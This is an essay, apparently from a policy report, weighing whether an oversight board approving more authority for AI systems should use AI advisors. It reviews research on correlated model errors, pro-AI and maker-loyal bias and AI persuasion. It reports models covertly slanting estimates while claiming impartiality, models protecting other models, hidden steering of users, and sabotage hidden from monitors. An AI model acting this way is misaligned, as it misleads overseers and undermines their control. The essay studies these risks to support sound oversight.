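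Human advisors may add the most. Suppose five AIs have a correlation of 0.5, so they are worth 1.7 independent advisors. Adding one person who is as accurate as each AI, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the total to 2.7 if the board weighted the advice correctly. Adding only more AIs with the same correlation could never raise the total above two. Kohli estimates that ten people answering his questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent advisors, roughly twice as many as his nine models.

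People's errors may be related to the models' errors, though, because the models learned from people's writing. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as the models' errors. This is weak evidence because it covers only five subject categories. A human advisor who asks a model for help before answering is even less independent.

Before relying on a group of advisors, the board can test it on questions with known answers. Some could come from the company's past decisions to give agents more permissions, whose results are now known. Engineers could create others by planting faults in some test files and leaving similar files unchanged. Each advisor would judge every case separately, and the board's staff would work out how accurate each one is and which advisors fail on the same cases.

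The staff should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. If each of the five advisors approves 12 of 50 bad requests and refuses only 2 of 50 good ones, they all lean towards approval, even if they rarely make mistakes on the same cases. The staff should also check the correlation between each pair of advisors. Hossain and colleagues show that a majority vote can get worse even as the average correlation falls, if the errors are concentrated in a small group of advisors.

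Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions. Most boards couldn't collect that many from their own past decisions, so they would need to add many planted faults. The questions should also be private or recent. Spiro flagged 27% of his forecasting questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training.

Like the scores used to train forecasters, the test covers only cases where somebody found out the answer, and adding more questions won't change that. Advisors that differ on planted faults may therefore still all misjudge whether a model is hiding something. Until the board has evidence that they don't, it should give five AIs that agree on that question little more weight than one.

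## Is AI advice about AI slanted, and can reviewers tell?

Consulting several AI advisors does little to protect a board from slanted advice if they all favour AI, because averaging their advice doesn't remove a slant they share. Researchers have found this slant in models' answers about careers, pay and degrees. It is less clear whether it extends to advice about AI's authority, and whether it would change a director's vote.

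### Careers, pay and degrees

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave three kinds of task to eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They began with 100 requests, each for five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to follow or what kind of company to start. An AI-related recommendation appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, with an average position of 1.2. Nearly every list about studying or start-ups included one, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

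A model that often recommends AI isn't necessarily biased. AI may be one of the five best sectors to invest in, and nobody has a correct list to compare the answers with. The wording of the questions probably mattered too. They all asked for the top or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

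The other two tasks had correct answers. For the second, the researchers took 2,004 jobs from US government pay records, half of them in AI. They matched the AI jobs with non-AI jobs from the same year, state, industry, occupation and pay level, and asked the models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

They then took 495 pairs of jobs and swapped the titles, leaving every other detail the same. Giving a job the AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The AI jobs in these pairs did pay more, but only by 2.7%. The models' premium for an AI title was therefore nearly four times the real one, and it made their predicted salaries about 7% higher than the real premium would have done (1.102/1.027 is about 1.07). (The researchers swapped whole titles because they had too few pairs that differed only in the word "AI", so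 other words in the titles may explain part of the effect.)

General enthusiasm for technology could produce the same result, so the third task compared AI degree programmes with other computing programmes, such as cybersecurity and database administration. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates each programme had awarded in a year, and overestimated the AI programmes' totals by about 28% relative to the others.

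All eleven models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree tasks, so a board is unlikely to find a neutral advisor among them. For salaries, the difference ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points. Trabelsi and colleagues warn that the models are not independent of one another, so their agreement doesn't amount to eleven separate confirmations.

None of the tasks concerned AI's authority, though. A model may overestimate what AI engineers earn because it was trained on years of excited articles about AI. Its training data will also have included many alarmed articles about AI escaping human control, which could make it advise caution about letting an AI run research. The same model could therefore recommend AI shares and refuse the research division's request. There is also no way to convert a 10% error in a salary estimate into an error in the probability that a model is trustworthy.

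### Attitudes to AI and to its makers

Trabelsi and colleagues' review of earlier work cites a survey-based study by Bojic and colleagues (2025), which found that language models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. But it is possible to view AGI favourably and still have strict views on who should control it.

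The same review cites Laurito and colleagues (2025), who found that models used as judges tend to prefer AI-written text. This could affect the board even if its advisor is not slanted on the question of AI's powers. If the research division's model writes the request and a worried engineer writes the objection, an AI comparing them may favour the request because of its style. The board could reduce this risk by having one person rewrite both documents in the same plain form.

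Bo and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences between algorithms and human experts were inconsistent. A single "pro-AI" score would therefore be misleading, since a model might favour AI on one task and people on another. Some researchers have also reported models protecting other models.

An advisor may also favour the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

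For one of the prompts, a DeepSeek model received an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and had to say whether the story was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It answered no and pointed out that OpenAI was facing lawsuits of its own. This was one of the most favourable answers in the experiment, so it isn't typical, but the question is close to one a regulator might ask.

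Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar bias in forecasts. In their test, a user asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies.

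The two studies found different results for OpenAI's models, which defended their maker in discussions of bad news but not in forecasts. So a board can't assume that an advisor that shows no bias towards its maker on one task will be impartial on another. These results strengthen the case for consulting another developer's model about the research division's request, though that model may still favour AI.

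### How far AI can move people

Slanted advice matters to the board only if directors follow it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

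| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours before the first round, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

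The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes an earlier study of almost 77,000 people, in which the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

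As a simple precaution, the board could limit each AI memo to a dozen factual claims and have staff check all of them before directors read it. Directors would lose some useful information but could ask for more on a particular point.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for a board than for a country with regular elections, because directors who vote the day they read the advice may give a model new powers that it keeps after the effect fades. A delay between the advice and the vote might help, though the experiment did not measure how much the effect fades in a week or two.

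Opinions are also an imperfect guide to decisions. In another of these experiments, an AI told to raise money for Save the Children persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a comparison group gave. Professional canvassers raised the amount by about 7 pence. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who discussed a donation with an AI gave no more or less than people who talked to another person or got no advice, even though they rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

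The goal of the conversation may explain some of the difference, since an advisor that isn't trying to raise donations could lead some people to give more and others to give less. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate to charity, but its effects on their opinions were not correlated with its effects on their actions. So the board can't infer from a 13-point shift in opinion how many votes would change.

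Directors also differ from paid survey participants because they have the evidence in front of them, colleagues to argue with and some responsibility for the result. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. However, the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial mostly followed their AI agent's lean even when working in their own field, so expertise may not be enough protection.

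### AI advice compared with informed deliberation

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the AI which way to push. A board would normally ask for help, not persuasion, so it matters how the AI affects people's views without such instructions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from a set of 65, and the rest discussed travel.

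The researchers compared the changes in opinion with the results of earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then gives its views again. If AI moves people in the same direction as this process, that is some evidence that it is informing rather than manipulating them.

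Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This association was statistically significant, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

The result is relevant to the board because six of the twelve topics were about chatbots, such as whether a chatbot may use people's past conversations without telling them, or give answers that some people find offensive. On these topics too, the models moved opinion in broadly the same direction as deliberation did. This is probably the best evidence against the fear that AI will distort any discussion of rules for AI. But the proposals were about how chatbots should talk to people, and a model might respond differently to a question about which decisions AI may make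 alone.

AI advice can also be slanted when its effects are positively associated with those of deliberation. Suppose a higher score on each of three proposals means fewer limits on chatbots. If deliberation shifts the average scores by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.4, and conversations with an AI shift them by +0.9, +0.5 and −0.1, the two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, yet the AI has moved every score 0.3 further towards fewer limits. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could mark each chatbot proposal as loosening or tightening limits on AI and check whether conversations with the models shifted opinion further towards loosening than deliberation did.

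The AI conversations also left the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average views essentially unchanged, while the deliberative polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models agreed too readily with each user, but they did not test this. If they are right, directors who consult an AI separately may come to the meeting more attached to the views they already had.

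*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is indirectly relevant to the board's question. Its 746 American participants divided budgets between AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their own data. In one format, each participant discussed the budget with four AI agents, and participants' own allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points. When an AI agent interviewed participants and then argued on their behalf, their own allocations changed by 13.9 points.

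It is hard to say how much of this change AI caused, because every format involved AI and no participants simply answered twice without it. The experiment also wasn't designed to detect a slant towards AI. All the priorities were safety measures of some kind, so moving money between them is not clearly good or bad for AI. In a separate set of almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages had more influence on the final budget, which fits the finding that AI persuades people by the amount it writes.

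### Noticing a slant

People seem to be bad at noticing when an AI is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. People who talked to an AI that promoted the sponsored books chose one 61.2% of the time. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and when the AI was told to hide it, fewer than 10% did.

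Approving a powerful AI matters much more than choosing an e-book, so directors would presumably pay more attention, but attention alone may not be enough. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). In DeliberationBench, people rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, yet the models changed people's views in much the same way. So directors' impressions of an advisor would be a poor check on its advice.

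Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether its advice is slanted. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one example, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model first calculated 54 million, then repeatedly revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning contained repeated claims that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest answer.

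A careful reader would at least have seen that the model was considering the bet. Some other models disclosed more, and Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause. The board can't count on such disclosure, but it can repeat the question with one irrelevant detail changed. If the AI expresses more confidence in the safety tests when the file names the AI's own maker, the board has found a slant that it couldn't have found in a single answer. Finke and Casper likewise conclude that normal use won't reveal the loyalty they measured, and that people need statistical tests on many answers to detect it.

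An AI writing assistant can also slant what directors write and believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that favoured one side, and it affected both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people who had written about politics with AI's help objected to many of the ways it misrepresented them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about the distortions. So a director who notices a slant in an AI-assisted draft may keep the draft anyway. This is a good reason for directors to write their first statement of reasons themselves.

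### Whether warnings help

A short warning can make AI less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that AI can present information selectively and that people can instruct it to persuade. On average, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable extra benefit. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

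But warnings don't always work. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labelling books as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the AI's influence. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked because it explained how an AI might mislead, while the "Sponsored" label only marked a product, though nobody has compared the two directly.

A warning that halves the influence of slanted advice could change the decision of a board with a strict standard. In the earlier example, slanted advice raised the board's confidence from 87% to 92%, past the 90% it needed. With a warning, confidence might rise only to 89.5%, and the directors would refuse. But the warning could have the same effect on sound advice. If the evidence justifies 92%, the warned directors would be wrong to refuse. Orchinik and Rand tested only AIs instructed to persuade, and they leave open whether people can learn to discount bad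 advice without also discounting good advice.

The board should probably still give a warning, since doing so takes little effort. People who are warned become more resistant in general, but they still don't know which sentence to distrust. To find out, they need to check particular claims or ask the same question again with one detail changed.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiments on AI advice about AI regulation or AI authority, although one may exist. DeliberationBench and the budget study come closest, but neither asked people whether an AI should be allowed to act without approval. An experiment to fill this gap would need two parts, one for the models and one for the people they advise.

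The first part would measure the slant. Researchers would collect requests to give an AI system more authority, including past requests whose results are known and others with planted faults. They would write a second version of each request in which a team of human contractors asks for the same permission on the same evidence, much as Trabelsi and colleagues swapped job titles. Several models would then recommend approval or refusal for every version, without seeing both versions of a request together.

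If a model approved 30% of the bad requests from AI systems but only 18% of the bad requests from contractors, it would appear to be biased towards AI by 12 percentage points. However, the twin files can't match perfectly, because thousands of copies of one model can fail together in a way that a team of contractors can't. The researchers should therefore decide the right answer for each file separately and count errors against it. People working without AI should judge the files too, since they may also be biased.

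The second part would test whether a slant changes decisions. People with experience of approving risky projects would judge the AI requests in one of four randomly chosen groups:

- no AI advice;
- advice from an ordinary model;
- advice from a model with instructions to favour approval;
- advice from a model with instructions to favour refusal.

Half of the people in each group with advice would first read a warning. Everyone would record a verdict before and after any advice, and those who got advice would say whether they thought the advisor leaned and in which direction. Results from the ordinary model would show what happens in practice, and results from the two instructed models would show whether people can recognise a lean that is certainly there.

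The experiment would have to be fairly large. If advice raised the rate of wrong approvals from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 independent verdicts on bad requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For a rise from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 per group. A board that handles a few requests a year could not detect such an effect from its own records, so companies or regulators would have to fund the experiment jointly.

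The results could support different rules. If ordinary models favoured AI and reviewers followed their advice without noticing the slant, the board would have good reason to forbid AI recommendations before the vote. If the models favoured AI but reviewers who had been warned corrected for it without refusing more good requests, a warning might be enough. If the models treated AI systems and contractors alike, fear of a slant in ordinary models would be a weak reason to give up their help, though a model hiding its aims might still behave well in the experiment.

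## What leaving AI out costs in decision quality

A board that works without AI loses sound advice along with slanted advice. Nobody has measured how much worse this makes decisions about AI's authority, but measurements from many other tasks give some idea.

### People alone, people with AI, and AI alone

Experiments in this field compare up to three arrangements: people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The difference between people with AI and people alone measures what the board gives up by excluding AI. The difference between people with AI and AI alone measures how much of the AI's ability people waste. These two differences are easy to confuse. If people with AI do worse than AI alone, that is, if anything, a reason to let the AI decide rather than exclude it, but a cautious board wants to avoid letting the AI decide.

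*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that do not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

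| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it, which is a substantial advantage for a board to give up.

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is reassuring, but the newer one needs some caution. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true gain may be below 0.53. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. (A board that used this analysis to decide whether it needs AI's help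 would already be relying on AI's help.)

Results on individual tasks vary a lot around the averages. One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same screen layout for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People classifying photographs of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

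In both tasks, people gained from the AI even where it was worse than they were. In the 2026 analysis, however, people gained a lot from AI that was better than they were at the task, but not from AI that was worse. How much leaving AI out worsens decisions therefore depends on whether the AI is better than the directors at the task. It is almost certainly better at finding two contradictory entries in a million lines of work logs. Nobody knows whether it is better at judging if a well-behaved model will stay loyal once it has more power.

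Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains in experiments where people and AI did different parts of a task, as they would in a review where AI searches the logs and people weigh what it finds. But this is only an association, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### When the AI is wrong

Averages also combine the cases where AI was right with the cases where it was wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, designed an experiment to separate them. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each review ten intensive-care cases and rate how worried they were about the patient, from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they worried more about patients who needed emergency care than about those who didn't. They judged some cases without AI and others with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the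 patient's data, or both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct. When its predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it is the gap between two ratings, and that gap can become negative. Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergencies four points higher on average than other cases. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 6.4 points, and a fall of 100% closes it. After a fall of 120%, the nurses worry more on average about the other cases than about the emergencies.

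Many of the cases the AI got wrong were easy for nurses who worked without it. Nurses who saw its prediction got these cases wrong too, even though they had the same vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's notes made little difference, even when they didn't support its prediction. Rayo explains in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. Directors would also have the evidence, but this experiment suggests that it would protect them from the AI's mistakes less than one might hope.

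The participants were mostly undergraduates, and the largest losses come from the AI's worst predictions. Taking the middle of each range, the AI would have to be that misleading in over a third of cases before the nurses' average performance fell. AI warnings may well do good in ordinary hospital use. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients at one American hospital. Where staff had an AI warning system, the share of patients who had a cardiopulmonary arrest, went to intensive care or needed a rapid response team was 10.4 percentage points lower. (The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the difference.)

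AI can improve average performance and still do serious damage in a few cases. The average matters a great deal for a hospital with thousands of patients, but an oversight board decides only a few requests a year, and one wrong approval could outweigh the gains from all the others.

Good AI can also make people stop checking its work. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs for a software job. He gave some an AI that was about 85% accurate and others one that was about 75% accurate, and told them which they had. The recruiters with the less accurate AI made better choices because they spent longer on each application and checked its output.

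Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend buying worse AI, but directors may stop checking an AI advisor's work after it has been right about costs, schedules and test statistics for two years. If it then gives slanted advice on a request for more authority, they may not check that either.

### When people ignore good advice

People also make the opposite mistake. In the working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and some also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

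| Who judged the statements | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where it was confident, and otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI where it was confident, and otherwise people who did not see its estimate | 74.7% |

People did about 3.5 percentage points worse here without AI. Nearly all of that difference came from cases where the AI was confident. In the other cases, people did about equally well with or without its estimate. If that held for the board, a director would lose little by not hearing from an unsure advisor, but the board can't know in advance that the advisor will be unsure.

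People who saw the AI's estimate would have done slightly better still if they had copied it. They didn't, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. In earlier work, by contrast, Agarwal had found that professional radiologists distrusted the AI but did not overrate themselves. Directors might resemble either the people in this study or the radiologists.

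The participants also put in less effort when they had the AI. They consulted outside sources on 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. Their own judgment was hardly worse overall, but it was somewhat worse on statements that the AI confidently rated false.

These results seem to conflict with the nurse experiment, where people followed the AI too much. Both could happen if people tend to move part of the way towards whatever the AI suggests, because they would then gain less than they could when it is right and still lose a lot when it is badly wrong. The fact-checkers could also look up the answer, which the nurses couldn't. A director judging whether a model is loyal is in the nurses' position, even though they can look up a log entry.

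As AI improves, decisions made without it probably lose more accuracy by comparison. On a sample of the same statements, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right 86.4% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues predict, based on how people used GPT-4o's estimates, that people who saw Sol's would get 83.0% right. People working alone got 68.9% right, so excluding AI would now lower accuracy by about 14 points, four times as much as with GPT-4o. Nobody has tested people with Sol. Also, when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 were due to faults or ambiguities in the answer key. Still, a board that banned AI in 2024 may be giving up far more accuracy under the same ban in 2026.

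All of this assumes that the AI's estimates are calibrated. The researchers could calibrate the AI because they had thousands of statements with known answers, but the board has no comparable set of known answers about trustworthiness. If an advisor's estimate of "90% likely to be trustworthy" should be 70%, a director who follows it closely will do worse than one who partly discounts it.

### AI against the best human forecasters

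Much of the board's task is forecasting what the model would do with more authority. Until mid-2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals scored higher in all four, though one of the differences could have been due to chance, and their lead was largest in the last.

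Within about a year, AI appears to have caught up with some of the best human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

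ForecastBench is the institute's running test of forecasting. As Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics. Critics have several objections to the claim of parity:

- Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024.
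- Few of the questions have resolved so far, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most of those had short horizons or came from databases.
- On the market questions, forecasters get the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price by August, so a system could do well on those questions by copying it.

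Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The Cup isn't a strict test either. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Even so, it is now hard to argue that AI has nothing to offer a board that needs a forecast.

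These contests compare people with AI systems, so they don't measure how much AI's help improves a person's forecasts, which is what the board would want to know. The human side is not free of AI either, since top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The paper also estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. Part-time directors rarely have a week to spare, so if they can't use AI, they may have to vote without that research.

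### How quickly views of AI go out of date

Directors who work without AI must rely more on what they already believe about it, and even specialists' beliefs have quickly become outdated. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, its author had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the progress since then as more than almost anyone had thought possible. Metaculus's projection may also have been too slow, but it could still prove right, because parity on one test doesn't mean surpassing the professionals on another.

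A director who underestimates AI may be too cautious or not cautious enough. One who thinks the new model isn't good enough to choose experiments may refuse a safe request, while one who thinks it isn't clever enough to hide sabotage from the company's monitors may approve an unsafe one. Both are relying on last year's impression of what models can do, and leaving AI out of the review won't correct it.

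Human advisers can bring directors up to date, and not all of the advisers need to be specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. An unassisted panel could therefore include some good general forecasters without obviously losing accuracy, but it would still need somebody who had used the latest models.

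### Forecasting skill and judgments of trust

A good forecasting record is only weak evidence that an AI can judge whether another AI is trustworthy. As noted earlier, undetected sabotage counts as no sabotage when a forecasting question resolves. There are also problems with the kind of question the board is asking.

The board wants to know what will happen *if* it approves, which forecasters call a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought these systems were still behind superforecasters.

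Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because if the board refuses the request, nobody learns what the model would have done. An advisor could therefore warn boards against safe models for years without any of its forecasts being scored as wrong.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose careful companies approve requests only after months of testing, and trouble follows 1% of approvals. An AI might correctly forecast a 1% chance of trouble for companies that approve, but a company that skipped the testing might face a higher risk. The board needs to know what its own approval would cause, and the 1% partly reflects how careful the other companies were.

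Rarity is another difficulty. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. Suppose that 2% of approvals lead to sabotage that somebody detects. A forecaster who knows this and always answers 2% can expect a score of

$$0.02\times(1-0.02)^2+0.98\times(0.02)^2=0.0196$$

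A forecaster who thinks sabotage never happens, and always answers 0%, can expect 0.0200. The difference is 0.0004. By comparison, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists gaps of at least 0.02 between superforecasters and the best language-model system then on the ForecastBench leaderboard, which is fifty times as large. An advisor could be completely blind to sabotage and hardly lose a place in the rankings. (A logarithmic score would punish the 0% forecast severely, but only after somebody had detected a case.)

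AI forecasts could still help with other parts of the decision, such as whether the monitoring team will be fully staffed by March or when an outside audit will finish. There are many such questions and they have answers soon, so the board can check the AI's record. The board should be more careful with a forecast that a rival will catch up in two months, because that forecast is also an argument for approval and the board may vote before anyone can check it.

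### How likely must a slant be?

A board with only one panel can also use the invented error rates from the two-panel example to help decide whether to let that panel use AI. The assisted panel wrongly approves 5% of unsafe requests with a sound advisor and 60% with a slanted one, and wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests. The unassisted panel wrongly approves 20% of unsafe requests and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones.

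Let *q* be the probability that the advisor is slanted. Exclusion leads to fewer wrong approvals when

$$0.05(1-q)+0.60q>0.20$$

The left side equals 0.05 + 0.55*q*, so the condition is *q* > 0.15/0.55, or about 27%.

Exclusion also raises wrong refusals from 5% to 20%, and the board has to count those. Let *u* be the share of requests that are unsafe, and let a wrong approval cost *k* times as much as a wrong refusal. For the average request, exclusion saves *uk*(0.55*q* − 0.15) through fewer wrong approvals and costs 0.15(1 − *u*) through more wrong refusals. It pays when

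$$q>\frac{0.15}{0.55}\left(1+\frac{1-u}{uk}\right)$$

Suppose that 10% of requests are unsafe. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, excluding the AI advisor helps only if the advisor is more than 52% likely to be slanted. If a wrong approval does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to 30%. If it does less than about 3.4 times as much, exclusion doesn't help even if the advisor is certain to be slanted. The threshold never falls below 27%, however harmful wrong approvals are, because below that exclusion leads to more of them. If the AI-free review also takes longer, the harm from the delay raises the threshold.

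If a wrong approval is a hundred times as bad as a wrong refusal, the board would do better to refuse every request than to rely on either panel. Counting each wrong refusal as a loss of 1, the average loss per request is 0.9 if the board refuses everything without review, and 2.18 if it relies on the unassisted panel or on the assisted panel at the break-even point. Requiring both panels to approve would reduce the loss to about 0.65 if their errors were independent, so two panels could be worth the expense even though one is not. But if their errors overlapped as far as possible, the loss would be about 1.1, and refusing everything would again be better.

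The table shows how likely a slant must be before excluding AI is the better choice. This threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. Every row except the last assumes that 10% of requests are unsafe.

| Assumption | Counting wrong approvals only | Wrong approval costs 10 times as much | Wrong approval costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 27% | 52% | 30% |
| Unassisted panel gets only 10% wrong in both directions | 9% | 17% | 10% |
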